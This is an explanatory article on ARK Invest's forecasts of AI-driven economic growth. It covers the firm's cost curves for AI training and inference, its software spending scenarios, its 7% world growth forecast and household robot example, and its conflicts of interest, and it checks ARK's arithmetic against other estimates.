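# ARK Invest's Forecasts of AI-Driven Economic Growth

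## What is ARK Invest, and why does it publish forecasts about AI?

ARK Invest is an American investment firm that specializes in companies developing new technologies. Cathie Wood founded it in 2014 and still runs it as chief executive and chief investment officer. Since 2017 the firm has published a yearly research report, Big Ideas, on the technologies it expects to reshape the economy and how much money it expects them to make. The tenth edition came out in January 2026. In its opening chapter, *The Great Acceleration*, ARK's chief futurist, Brett Winton (2026), forecasts that world economic growth will rise sharply, reaching 7.3% in real terms in 2030, while the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects 3.1%.

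Real GDP growth is the yearly rise in the market value of an economy's output, after removing inflation. The world economy doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% annual growth and in about ten years at 7.3%. ARK's spokespeople differ slightly on when faster growth will arrive. In a recorded talk, *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, Winton (2026) said growth would average above 7% in the second half of this decade. Wood, introducing the same edition in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview* (2026), spoke of growth moving toward that range by 2030.

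Wood attributes the acceleration to an investment boom and to higher productivity, or more output per hour of work. AI plays the largest part in both, so ARK also forecasts the cost of training, the computation that builds an AI model, and of inference, the computation that runs it. ARK also has views on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, though forecasters use different tests for it.

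### The firm and its research

ARK's best-known products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), baskets of investments whose shares trade like stocks. Many ETFs copy a market index, but ARK's are actively managed, meaning its staff choose the companies. The most prominent, the ARK Innovation ETF, became famous at the height of the pandemic after big bets on companies such as Tesla (Fortune, 2024). Tesla is still its largest holding, at about 10% of the portfolio, according to Greengold's Morningstar analysis, *ARK Innovation ETF*.

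ARK publishes much of its research for free, whereas investment firms usually keep theirs for themselves and their clients. ARK Invest's *Research Center* website says the firm does this to teach investors about new technologies and to get feedback on its work. Wood gives another reason, saying she founded the firm because there was an unmet need for its research, which she compares with work that investment banks used to do. She says start-ups now use ARK's estimates of market size in their pitches to investors.

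ARK also uses its research to market its funds. The introduction to ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023* (2023) says that every investor should have a "strategic allocation to innovation", which those funds offer. In its press release for the tenth edition, which covers 13 ideas ranging from AI to space and biology, ARK Invest (2026) promised to help investors "Own What's Next".

Several analysts write the chapters. Wood credits Tasha Keeney with work on robotaxis, for example, and Sam Korus with work on rockets and nuclear power. The growth forecast and the theory behind it are mainly Winton's work. He has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT, worked at the asset manager AllianceBernstein at the same time as Wood, and joined ARK in February 2014. He presents his arguments in Big Ideas, white papers and recorded talks.

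### How AI moved to the center

Winton laid the groundwork in May 2019, when he was ARK's director of research. Economists use the term "general purpose technology" for inventions, such as the steam engine, that spread through the whole economy. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Winton (2019) surveyed the academic literature and scored past inventions from 1 to 10 by how widely economic historians accept them as general purpose technologies. The steam engine and electricity scored 10, computers and the internet 6, and the airplane 1.

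He then assumed that each technology affects productivity along the same 35-year curve. For about the first seven years, the technology holds productivity back while businesses scrap old equipment and invest in new. It then brings strong gains for about fourteen years, and those gains fade over the next fourteen. Winton multiplied this curve by each technology's score and added the results to estimate how much innovation had helped or hindered the economy at each date since 1780.

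To extend the series into the future, he needed scores for current technologies. Historians have not yet written about these, so he used the scores he thought future historians would give. He gave neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, a 6, the same as the internet. He gave blockchain, the shared digital ledger that cryptocurrencies run on, a 7, the highest of the 14 technologies on his list. The combined wave was three times as high as any before it, with peak productivity about nine years away.

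That last result depends heavily on the scores Winton chose and on how many technologies he counted. He conceded that economists have trouble measuring these effects, that different technologies do not really follow one curve, and that some historians doubt the concept of a general purpose technology is precise enough to be useful. He called the paper's forecasts and comparisons crude, "intentionally so given the time horizon".

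Since then, ARK has attached steadily more importance to AI. Big Ideas 2023 said neural networks "should prove more momentous than the introduction of the internet". By 2026, ARK was comparing AI to electrification and saying AI might surpass it, and Winton was calling AI the "central dynamo" that speeds up everything else ARK follows.

He also changed how he treats investment. In 2019 he wrote that new general purpose technologies often impede growth in their early years, citing electrification, which held the economy back for more than a decade before factories learned to use it. In 2026 he counts spending on data centers and robotaxis as the first of several ways in which technology raises growth. The two positions can be reconciled, since building a data center adds to GDP during construction, even if the finished center takes years to raise productivity. But the newer forecast makes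 little allowance for the kind of delay he described in 2019.

### The convergence thesis

ARK sorts the technologies it follows into five "innovation platforms": AI, robotics, energy storage, public blockchains and multiomics (the large-scale collection and analysis of biological data). To qualify, a technology must fall steeply in cost, be useful in many sectors, and serve as a base for further inventions. Winton took these tests from the economic literature on general purpose technologies.

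The tests exclude some fashionable technologies, such as quantum computing, which Winton thinks has improved too slowly. Google has doubled the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, only once in more than four years. He estimates that even if the number doubled every two years from now on, a quantum computer could not break a common form of encryption until about 2044.

Convergence is ARK's thesis that progress in one platform improves the others or raises demand for them. Better neural networks make self-driving cars possible, and the cars collect data that can improve neural networks. The thesis matters for the growth forecast because, if such links are strong, a forecaster who studies each technology separately will underestimate all of them. ARK's white paper *Platforms Of Innovation* sets out the thesis at length and ties convergence to a "step change" in economic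 growth.

ARK's staff measure the links by estimating how much advances in one technology could increase the potential market value of another. They score each estimate on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means a tenfold increase, 2 a hundredfold increase, and about 0.3 a doubling. They score the two directions of each link separately, and the effect of neural networks on self-driving cars scores much higher than the reverse.

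ARK measures a technology's importance as a catalyst by adding up the scores of all the links that lead out of it. In the 2023 edition, neural networks scored 4.3, and none of the other 13 technologies scored above 2.0. If that 4.3 were spread evenly over those 13, neural networks would roughly double the potential market of each. ARK measures a technology's sensitivity to the others by adding up the scores of the links that lead into it. Self-driving vehicles scored highest, at 2.2, which corresponds to a market about 160 times as large as it would be without the other advances.

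For Big Ideas 2026, Winton condensed the network into a single index, which ARK calls convergence network density. It measures the combined strength of the links on a 100-point scale, where 100 is the maximum for a fully connected network. The index rose 20% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, each relative to the year before. The axis of Winton's chart ends at 40 points, so ARK still puts the links at well under half of the maximum.

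One of the new links behind the 2025 rise is that AI could increase demand for rocket launches. AI companies want more computing power than they can easily build on the ground, where a data center needs land, permits and a supply of electricity. Winton proposes putting the chips on satellites and running them on solar power. He estimates that computing in orbit costs about 30% more per token (a unit of text, roughly a short word, used to measure AI usage) than on the ground at today's launch prices, but could cost about 25% less at the launch prices ARK expects in future. Putting 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit would require up to 60 times the launch capacity that ARK previously thought SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, would need to complete its Starlink satellite network by 2030.

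Three years earlier, ARK's 2023 scores ranked reusable rockets as the technology least sensitive to the others. Their total score was 0.2, which means the other technologies would make the market about 1.6 times as large. A sixtyfold increase would score nearly 1.8, though the comparison is loose because the 2023 figure measures market value and the new one measures mass launched. The change came largely from a new idea, which Winton dates to the second half of 2025 and Wood says Musk inspired.

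A rise in network density can reflect a change in ARK's thinking as easily as a change in the economy. ARK notes under its 2023 charts that the scores are subject to its own views. It has also changed the list of technologies since 2023, dropping 3D printing and adding humanoid robots and distributed energy. The scores still have some use, because ARK's analysts have to state how strong they think each link is, and readers can see which links matter most to the forecast. A claim such as the one about orbital computing costs will also eventually prove right or wrong. But the 35% summarizes ARK's expectations, so it isn't independent evidence that they are correct.

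### The venture fund and the conflict of interest

ARK invests in several of the AI companies whose success it forecasts. Most of the leading AI developers were private for years, and the ARK Venture Fund exists partly to let ordinary investors put money into such companies. In April 2024, ARK announced a stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The stake was worth roughly $2 million, about 4% of the fund's $54 million at the time, and the fund held it through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to own a single investment. Another 5% or so of the fund was in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

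Both shares have grown since. On May 31, 2026, the fund had 8.48% of its value in OpenAI, 6.40% in Anthropic and 11.38% in SpaceX, according to the online explainer *Cathie Wood's Ark Venture Fund Is Sitting on SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic*. Together, the three companies made up more than a quarter of the fund. The fund's exposure to xAI, Musk's AI company, comes through SpaceX, which merged with xAI. ARK Invest (2026) told investors in April that the merger had helped to raise the fund's value in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX went public in June, and all three companies were still in the portfolio on September 30, according to ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund Portfolio* (2026). The same list includes the chipmaker Nvidia, the data-center company CoreWeave and two makers of humanoid robots, Figure AI and Apptronik.

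ARK's exposure to OpenAI now extends beyond its venture fund. During a $122 billion funding round, OpenAI said it would offer some of its shares through several of ARK's ETFs, according to Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs*.

This creates a conflict of interest. ARK earns fees on the money in its funds, so it gains when its forecasts persuade people to invest and when the funds' holdings rise in value. The venture fund is also expensive. By ARK Invest's own figures, its annual costs before any reimbursement are 3.49% to 4.19% of an investor's money, depending on the share class. The firm promotes the fund and the report together. The fund's sales page, ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund*, advertises exposure to SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic beneath a banner for Big Ideas 2026, "The Investment Opportunity Report". One copy of the report's 2023 edition opens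 with a disclosure that a promoter, Resolute Investment Managers, receives 25% of the advisory fees from any client it refers to ARK.

The 2023 edition lists Winton as both chief futurist and a member of the venture fund's investment committee. In his 2026 talk, he moves directly from the growth forecast to advice, warning that investors without enough exposure to innovation could lose money while the economy booms. In August, ARK Invest (2026) told clients that its AI thesis was "unfolding faster than expected". Its evidence was the revenue of Anthropic, a company ARK partly owns, which had climbed from an annual rate of $9 billion in December to $65 billion in July.

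ARK's defense is that it does all this openly. It lists its funds' holdings, publishes its research for free, invites criticism, and discloses in its papers that it may have a financial interest in the companies mentioned. Readers can therefore check which forecasts favor which holdings. Many investment firms offer less, but ARK's openness has limits. The 2023 edition, for example, gives the total for each technology as a number but shows the scores for individual links only as thicker or thinner lines on a diagram, so an outsider cannot recalculate the totals or replace a score that looks too high.

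ARK's enthusiasm for AI also came before its stake in OpenAI. In 2019, five years before the venture fund announced that investment, Winton already expected neural networks to create more than $10 trillion of stock market value. ARK's interest in rockets is harder to separate from its financial interests. Winton gave rockets the lowest possible score, 1 out of 10, in 2019, and they became central to ARK's account of AI only in 2026, in an edition that drew on an idea from the head of SpaceX. The fund was selling SpaceX shares to the public at the time.

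## How does ARK forecast AI costs and their effect on office work?

ARK expects AI to become cheap enough for businesses to use almost everywhere. Its analysts use Wright's Law, a pattern the engineer Theodore Wright found in the cost of building airplanes, to estimate how fast AI costs will fall. ARK bases much of Big Ideas on this law, according to Fortune's *Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar in value to $200 trillion* (2023).

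### Wright's Law and Moore's Law

Wright found that costs fell 15% each time the total number of airplanes ever built doubled. The general formula is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative output, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by 1 − 2^(−b). For Wright's airplanes, b was about 0.23.

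Moore's Law, the better-known rule for computer chips, depends on time instead of output. It predicts that the number of transistors on a chip will double every 18 months to two years. Historically, this has cut costs by about 30% a year.

Wright's Law predicts costs from cumulative output, so anyone who uses it to predict costs in 2030 must also predict how much the industry will have produced by then. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 37.5%, costs fall 37.5% a year when output doubles every year, but only about 21% a year when it doubles every two years.

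When output grows at a steady exponential rate, the two laws are hard to tell apart. If x grows as e^(gt), where t is time and g is the growth rate, then cost under Wright's Law falls as e^(−bgt), a constant percentage every year. Past data then can't show whether production lowered costs or whether research would have lowered them anyway. Lower costs can also increase production, since cheaper products sell more. The laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of output changes.

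### The cost of AI chips

ARK Invest's *AI Accelerators* (2022) applied Wright's Law to AI chips. ARK measured performance in "relative compute units", counting Nvidia's 2014 K80 chip as one unit. Nvidia's 2022 H100 scored 587. ARK divided the cost of buying and running each chip for three years by its score, and found that the cost per unit had fallen from $11,408 to $59, or 48% a year. It also estimated how many units Nvidia had produced, and concluded that each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost per unit by 37.5%. Those two rates imply that cumulative output grew about 2.6-fold a year.

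The analysis covers only five chips, and the last one, the H100, has a large effect on the result. The cost per unit fell about 38% a year from 2014 to 2020, then more than tenfold in two years with the H100. Part of that drop came from less precise arithmetic, because the H100 can use 8-bit numbers, while its predecessor used 16-bit ones. Chip designers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

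The choice of unit also builds in some of the relationship ARK was looking for. If Nvidia makes a chip twice as fast at the same price, the cost per unit halves and each chip sold counts as twice as much output. Faster chips therefore look like evidence for Wright's Law, whatever made them faster.

ARK extended the curve to 2030 and forecast a cost of 5 cents per unit. That would require costs to fall about 59% a year from 2022, faster than before. If costs fall 37.5% with each doubling of cumulative output, Nvidia and its competitors would have to raise that output about 34,000-fold in eight years.

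### The cost of training

By Big Ideas 2024, ARK was forecasting that hardware costs would fall 53% a year through 2030. It expected algorithmic improvements (better software and training methods) to cut training costs by a further 47% a year. After one year, computing power would cost 47% of what it did, and training a model to the same standard would take 53% as much of it, so the total cost would fall by about 75% (0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25). ARK was still using the 75% rate in March 2026, according to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030* (2026).

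Estimates from the research group Epoch AI imply a similar total decline, although its rates for chips and training differ widely from ARK's. *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. This is equivalent to costs falling about 33% a year, well below ARK's 53%. But according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, a decline of about 67%, compared with ARK's 47%. Combining Epoch's two rates gives a total decline of about 78% a year.

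ARK's 75% therefore looks reasonable, but Wright's Law explains less of it than ARK suggests. ARK derived only the hardware rate from the law, and that is the rate that looks too high. ARK's and Epoch's hardware rates may differ partly because Epoch averages over all the chips companies bought, while ARK's 2022 analysis compared each new generation with the last.

ARK has also changed its estimate several times. In ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020), the firm said training costs were dropping roughly tenfold a year, based partly on an image recognition system. Two years later, ARK estimated a decline of about 60% a year. On ARK Invest's podcast *FYI* (2023), the firm gave a rate of 70% and said the cost of matching GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had fallen from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. Differences in the annual rate compound, so over eight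 years costs fall about 1,500-fold at 60% a year and about 65,000-fold at 75%.

### The cost of using AI

For inference, ARK's analysts mainly report how fast prices have already fallen. In *AI Productivity*, a chapter of Big Ideas 2026, Downing and Soja (2026) found that the price of models scoring above 50% on nine benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, fell by 58% to 99.7% a year, and by more than 90% a year on eight of the nine. Another chapter, Downing and Soja's *AI Infrastructure* (2026), reports that the price of reaching a fixed score on a combined index fell more than 99%, from $28.90 to $0.10 per million tokens.

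Estimates over longer periods are lower. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), which draws partly on Epoch AI's data, reports that the price of matching GPT-4 has fallen about 300-fold since March 2023, or roughly 81% a year. MIT researchers estimate that frontier inference gets five to ten times cheaper each year, a decline of 80% to 90%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence Content Hub*.

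ARK's highest rates come from short periods that start with an expensive new model. The $28.90 was the price of o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built to reason at length before answering. Competitors soon offered similar abilities for much less, but such a drop is hard to repeat every year. A lower price per token also may not reduce the cost of a task by as much, because a cheap model may need many more tokens, or several attempts, to finish it.

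The market research firm Gartner (2026) predicts a much slower decline than ARK does. It expects a model with one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to cost over 90% less to run in 2030 than in 2025, a decline of about 37% a year. ARK's figures are for a fixed level of ability, so much of the saving comes from replacing a large model with a smaller one that does equally well. Gartner's forecast excludes that saving because it holds the model's size constant.

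### Why spending rises as prices fall

Training the best new model is getting more expensive, even as the cost of matching last year's models falls. According to Epoch AI, developers have increased the computing power used to train frontier language models fivefold a year since 2020. Its paper *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of a final training run roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. If both trends held, a year after a developer spent $100 million training a frontier model, matching it would cost $25 million and training the next frontier model would cost about $300 million.

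ARK acknowledges the difference. In a January 2025 newsletter that opens with Korus's *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve, & More* (2025), Frank Downing, who leads ARK's AI research, mentioned reports that frontier costs were "growing seemingly out of control". He argued that investors were underestimating the savings from better hardware and software. His colleague Jozef Soja said in a recorded talk, ARK Invest's *AI Productivity* (2026), that prices for the very best models have stayed fairly stable.

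This helps explain why customers' bills keep rising. The number of tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, rose about 25-fold in the year after December 2024. If its users had all paid 99% less per token, their total spending would have fallen by three-quarters. But OpenAI's annualized revenue more than tripled during 2025, from $6 billion to $20 billion. Many customers evidently used some of the savings to buy better models. ARK also expects growth in token use to raise GDP.

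ARK expects demand to keep growing faster than prices fall, so it forecasts that yearly spending on data center systems will rise from about $500 billion in 2025 to $1.4 trillion in 2030. These figures cover servers, networking and storage but not buildings or power, as Downing explains in ARK Invest's *AI Infrastructure* (2026). This spending grew 5% a year in the decade before ChatGPT and has grown 29% a year since. ARK's forecast implies growth of about 23% a year from 2025, which would be a slowdown.

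The market research firm IDC (2026) has a similar forecast, predicting that spending on AI infrastructure will reach $1.21 trillion in 2030. Spending in 2026 has also been higher than ARK expected. In January, ARK predicted that the largest cloud companies would invest more than $500 billion during the year. By August, four of them were planning to invest about $740 billion, according to Wing VC.

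### From cheap AI to office productivity

ARK's forecasts for office work start from the share of a worker's tasks that AI can take over. In *Productivity Gains Could Propel The AI Software Market To $14 Trillion*, Summerlin (2022) assumed that AI could automate 50% of a software developer's tasks, 75% of an office assistant's and 10% of a lawyer's. He then calculated that their output would rise to 2, 4 and 1.11 times its previous level.

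These numbers follow a simple formula. If AI does a share *a* of the work, the worker does only 1 − *a* of it and can produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much in the same hours. The gains are very large when *a* is high. Going from 50% to 75% automation doubles output, and so does going from 80% to 90%. The formula assumes that workers spend all the time they save on equally valuable work, and that AI's work needs no checking.

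Summerlin concluded AI could raise the average knowledge worker's productivity by nearly 140% by 2030, creating $56 trillion of value a year worldwide. (Knowledge workers are people who work mainly with information, such as accountants and programmers.) He assumed software companies would keep 25% of that value, which gave $14 trillion in revenue. He knew his estimates were unusually high. In the consulting firm McKinsey's middle scenario, AI would automate 15% of tasks by 2030, which would raise output by only about 18% under the same formula.

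In Big Ideas 2023, ARK Invest raised its forecast for productivity growth to more than fourfold by 2030. It valued the gain at about $200 trillion a year if every knowledge worker used AI, compared with $32 trillion in salaries. It also cut the share that software companies would keep from 25% to 10%, but still forecast up to $14 trillion in revenue. The 2024 edition's central estimate was $13 trillion, with possible outcomes ranging from $0.7 trillion to $37 trillion, so ARK's revenue forecast had barely changed despite large changes in its assumptions.

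### The 2026 software forecast

In Big Ideas 2026, the $13 trillion became the most optimistic of three scenarios. All three start from current annual software spending of $1.43 trillion, which has grown 14% a year over the past decade.

| | Moderate investment | Accelerated investment | Rapid mass adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of knowledge work automated | 31% | 61% | 81% |
| Reduction in working hours | 0% | 8% | 20% |
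| Yearly growth in knowledge-worker jobs | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Value created by AI | $22 trillion | $57 trillion | $117 trillion |
| Software spending in 2030 | $3.4 trillion | $7 trillion | $13 trillion |
| Yearly growth in software spending | 19% | 37% | 56% |

The growth rates match the totals. Over five years, 19% growth multiplies spending by about 2.4, and 56% growth multiplies it by about 9.2.

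Summerlin's formula also nearly reproduces the value figures. At 81% automation, each hour of work produces about 5.3 times as much. With 20% fewer hours, each worker produces about 4.2 times as much. ARK forecast a fourfold gain in 2023, but that gain now appears only in its top scenario. Soja's talk implies total knowledge-worker wages of roughly $35 trillion in that scenario. Multiplying those wages by the extra output gives about $114 trillion, close to ARK's $117 trillion.

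This calculation values all the extra work at current wages. If offices produced four times as many reports, contracts and programs, customers would probably pay less for each one. ARK's own growth forecast also suggests a smaller effect. In the same January 2025 newsletter, the firm expected world GDP in 2030 to be about $40 trillion higher than the IMF did, partly because of robots and other technologies. That difference is well below the value of AI office work in either of the two higher scenarios.

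ARK assumes that software companies will keep 10% of the value and add it to their current revenue. Their actual share will depend on competition. Downing wrote in 2025 that competition between AI developers would probably pass much of the benefit to users through lower prices and better performance. If prices fell 90% a year across the market, customers would have to buy about 16 times as much AI each year as the year before for spending to grow 56% annually.

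### Evidence from 2026

ARK's evidence on current productivity supports a much smaller gain than its scenarios require. Soja cites an OpenAI study suggesting that ChatGPT saves the average knowledge worker who uses it about 50 minutes a day. He values those minutes at $47, so a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself in half a day. Saving 50 minutes, or about 10% of an eight-hour day, would raise output by about 12% under Summerlin's formula. ARK's lowest scenario requires a gain of about 45% across all knowledge workers. The study also comes from OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and in which ARK owns a stake.

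AI companies' revenue is stronger evidence for ARK. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of about $29 billion at the end of 2025. By August 2026, two leading labs, evidently the same pair, had reached about $90 billion, according to Wing VC, which means their revenue tripled in eight months. If all the new software spending that ARK expects went to these two labs, their revenue would need to double every year through 2030 in the lowest scenario and triple every year in the highest. Other companies also sell AI software, so the two labs do not need to grow quite that fast.

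Total software spending has not yet accelerated nearly as much. Gartner forecast in April that it would reach $1.44 trillion in 2026, up 15.1%, according to Ontargetish's *Software Spend Hits $1.44 Trillion, Up 15.1%* (2026). That growth is only slightly above the earlier trend, and spending would still be about where ARK's forecast began, with one year less to reach ARK's 2030 figures. Reaching $3.4 trillion by 2030 would then take growth of about 24% a year, and reaching $13 trillion would take about 73%. The comparison is approximate because Gartner may count some AI spending under other headings.

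Other forecasts make ARK's lowest scenario look plausible. BCG's *AI and the Future of Software*, which uses a model the consulting firm built with Google, estimates that AI agents could do work worth $15 trillion to $20 trillion a year, creating about $3 trillion in potential revenue for software companies. BCG assumes that 10% to 30% of the value of that work will go to software, so ARK's 10% is at the bottom of that range. Oxford Economics' *AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* forecasts that American businesses' spending on AI-based products, including services and cloud computing as well as software, will rise from $230 billion to more than $1.75 trillion by 2030. ARK's $13 trillion scenario is several times larger than either estimate and depends on companies automating four-fifths of office work within five years.

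## How does ARK get to 7% growth, and do economists agree?

ARK's growth forecasts have varied widely in size and timing. The most extreme came in May 2022, when Wood tweeted that breakthroughs in AGI within 6 to 12 years could lift growth to 30–50% a year. Many readers mocked the tweet. Economists use the term "explosive growth" for growth about ten times today's rate, often defined as 30% a year or more. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years.

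ARK's formal forecasts are lower. In Big Ideas 2024, the firm predicted that world growth would average more than 7% a year for seven years. ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth, & More* (2024), a February newsletter, adds that 7% would exceed the growth rate of every year since 1950. The headline forecast in Big Ideas 2026, 7.3% in 2030, is easier to meet because it covers only one year. But in his talk on that edition, Winton expects growth to average more than 7% in the second half of the decade.

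Wood raised her growth forecast again in August 2026, writing that the number of tokens AI systems process had risen 25-fold in a year and that this was likely to push real growth "toward double digit territory". She did not say whether she meant US or world growth. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says, "The AI Riptide Is Already Underway"* that the 25-fold figure is ARK's own measure.

Even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to GDP, because GDP weights each product by what buyers spend on it and the price of tokens has fallen steeply. The two leading AI labs' combined annualized revenue is about $90 billion, less than 0.1% of world output. Tokens can bring double-digit growth only by making the rest of the economy far more productive.

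### The historical argument

ARK argues that new technologies have repeatedly moved the world economy to a faster rate of growth, and that another such step is due. Its newsletter measures growth by the time output would take to rise tenfold. At a yearly growth rate of g, that time is

T = ln 10 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Turning the formula around gives the growth rate behind each of ARK's figures.

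| Period | Technologies ARK credits | Years to grow tenfold | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.014% |
| 1000–1500 | Heavy plow | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 | 0.32% |
| Second industrial revolution | Combustion engine, telephone, electricity, railroad | 150 | 1.5% |
| Late 20th and early 21st centuries | Computer chips, personal computers, internet | 65 | 3.6% |
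| ARK's forecast to 2030 | Robotics, AI and its other platforms | about 30 | 8.0% |

Growth of 7% gives a tenfold time of 34 years, so ARK's "about 30" is slightly more optimistic than its own headline forecast.

ARK fits a line through the historical points and extends it to 2030. The horizontal axis of its chart shows the logarithm of the number of years left until 2050. If the vertical axis is logarithmic too, a straight line on the chart means

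T = A · (2050 − t)^b

where t is the date and A and b are constants. Whenever b is positive, T falls to zero as 2050 approaches, and growth becomes infinite. ARK therefore builds acceleration into the forecast when it chooses the axis, before it considers any evidence about AI.

The growth rate also depends heavily on the choice of end date. Suppose b is 1, so the tenfold time shrinks in proportion to the years left. Around 1990, near the middle of ARK's latest period, 2050 was 60 years away and the tenfold time was 65 years. In 2027, 2050 will be 23 years away, which gives a tenfold time of 25 years, or growth of 9.7% a year. With an end date of 2100, the same rule gives 43 years, or 5.5% a year.

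ARK Invest admits that its forecast depends heavily on the scaling. It chose 2050 because that date best fit the historical data, and it warns that slight changes could shift the timing of the acceleration.

For Big Ideas 2026, Winton redrew the chart using growth rates, with an axis that counts down to 2030. He also treats the past 125 years as one era of roughly 3% growth, whereas the newsletter split them into two eras, at 1.5% and 3.6%. This weakens the argument, because if growth has stayed near 3% since about 1900, then computers and the internet did not cause a step up in growth, and AI might not either.

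Other researchers have fitted similar curves, which mathematicians call hyperbolic. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted one to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. The growth rate instead peaked in the 1960s and fell as families had fewer children, and the world has a little over 8 billion people in 2026.

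In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for why such curves fit much of history. More people have more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people, so growth speeds up. David Roodman applied a similar model to world output in 2020. His median estimate was that growth would become infinite in 2047, though he did not take this literally. Critics such as Ben Garfinkel respond that estimates of ancient output are too rough to show a steady acceleration. The evidence may fit a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution just as well.

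AI could restart Kremer's loop if it takes over research, because companies can build computers much faster than families can raise children. ARK's newsletter supports the extrapolation with estimates of what particular machines could add to output, and does not rely on this mechanism.

### Four ways to raise growth

Winton (2026), in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*, lists four ways in which new technology raises GDP, using robotaxis as his example:

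- Companies invest more, because they have to buy the vehicles.
- The investment earns a better return, because a robotaxi can cover eight times as many miles as a private car.
- Paid services replace unpaid work, which GDP leaves out. Winton values the time Americans spend driving themselves at more than $4 trillion a year.
- Passengers can use the time they save to work, or to enjoy themselves.

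He estimates that extra investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points a year to world growth. Added to the IMF's 3.1%, that makes 5.0%, so the other three effects would have to add about 2.3 points to reach 7.3%.

The 1.9 points would require a huge investment boom. ARK expects yearly spending on data center systems to rise by about $900 billion between 2025 and 2030. That increase is less than 1% of world output, spread over five years, so most of the boost would have to come from robotaxis, AI software and data centers in orbit, or from the extra output that this equipment makes possible.

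Winton says much of the money had been "sitting in cash" at large technology companies. But companies usually keep their cash in bank deposits and bonds, which already finance other people's spending. New data centers also need electricians, chips and power that other projects could have used. Investment adds its full value to GDP only when it puts idle workers and materials to use.

In its 2024 newsletter, ARK gave a narrower account of where the growth would come from, saying that adaptive robots and robotaxis alone could supply almost all of the acceleration. It added that AI software, blockchains and multiomics could also transform the economy, but that official statistics might not capture their effects. On that account, the forecast depends mainly on how quickly machines take over driving and physical work. In her August 2026 post, Wood relies instead on the growth of AI use, though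 two years earlier ARK had been uncertain how AI software would affect measured GDP.

### The household robot

Winton's most detailed example is a humanoid robot that does the housework. An average American homeowner pays others about $2,600 a year to maintain the home and care for the household, and GDP includes this spending. GDP excludes the work that household members do themselves, which Winton values at $65,000 using average wages.

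Winton estimates that with a robot, the household would add about $62,000 a year to GDP. Of that, $20,000 is the yearly share of the robot's price, spread over a five-year life. Running the robot costs $3,600 for work the family used to pay for and $7,100 for chores that nobody used to do. The remaining $31,000 comes from the family's freed time, half of which he assumes they spend in paid work.

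In his talk, Winton rounds the total to $60,000 and calls it a "more than 30-fold" increase, but $60,000 is about 23 times $2,600.

Half of the gain depends on people choosing to work more. At an average wage of roughly $37 an hour, $65,000 is about 1,750 hours of housework a year. Spending half of that time in paid jobs would add about 17 hours of work a week to every household, including retired ones. Winton himself expects that people freed from driving will "likely" watch Netflix. Employers would also have to provide the extra work while other workers' hours were shrinking, since AI cuts working hours by 20% in ARK's most optimistic scenario for office work.

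The robot's price looks high too. Winton's figure of $20,000 a year, or $100,000 over five years, reflects what a family might be willing to pay. Competition usually pushes prices toward the cost of production, which is much lower. The parts for a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025, and Bank of America expects that to fall below $17,000 by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The Norwegian start-up 1X already rents out a household robot for $499 a month, or about $6,000 a year. Cheaper robots would leave families better off but add less to GDP per robot. And if a family buys an imported robot, making it adds to another country's GDP.

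A rise in GDP of this kind also overstates how much people's lives improve. Economists illustrate the problem with a man who marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, which lowers GDP even though she does the same work. In Winton's example, GDP rises instead. The family was already getting $65,000 worth of housework, but most of it is counted in GDP only when they start paying for a robot or take paid jobs. They benefit from more free time and a better-kept home, but they are not 23 times better off.

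Winton multiplies the gain by the country's 90 million owner-occupied homes and gets about $6 trillion, or 20% of American GDP. He calculates that if robots spread to 80% of homes in five years, American growth would rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. The arithmetic is sound, since 80% of 20% is 16% of GDP, which adds about 3 percentage points a year over five years.

But reaching 80% of those homes would take 72 million robots. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. If shipments grow at a constant rate between those years, the five-year worldwide total will be about 2.4 million for all uses.

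Demand and production are both growing quickly from a small base. ARK research associate Akaash TK reports that 1X sold out its first year's production of 10,000 robots in five days. Another maker, Figure, went from building one robot a day to one an hour. A factory running at that speed around the clock would make 8,760 robots a year, so building 72 million in five years would take more than 1,600 such factories.

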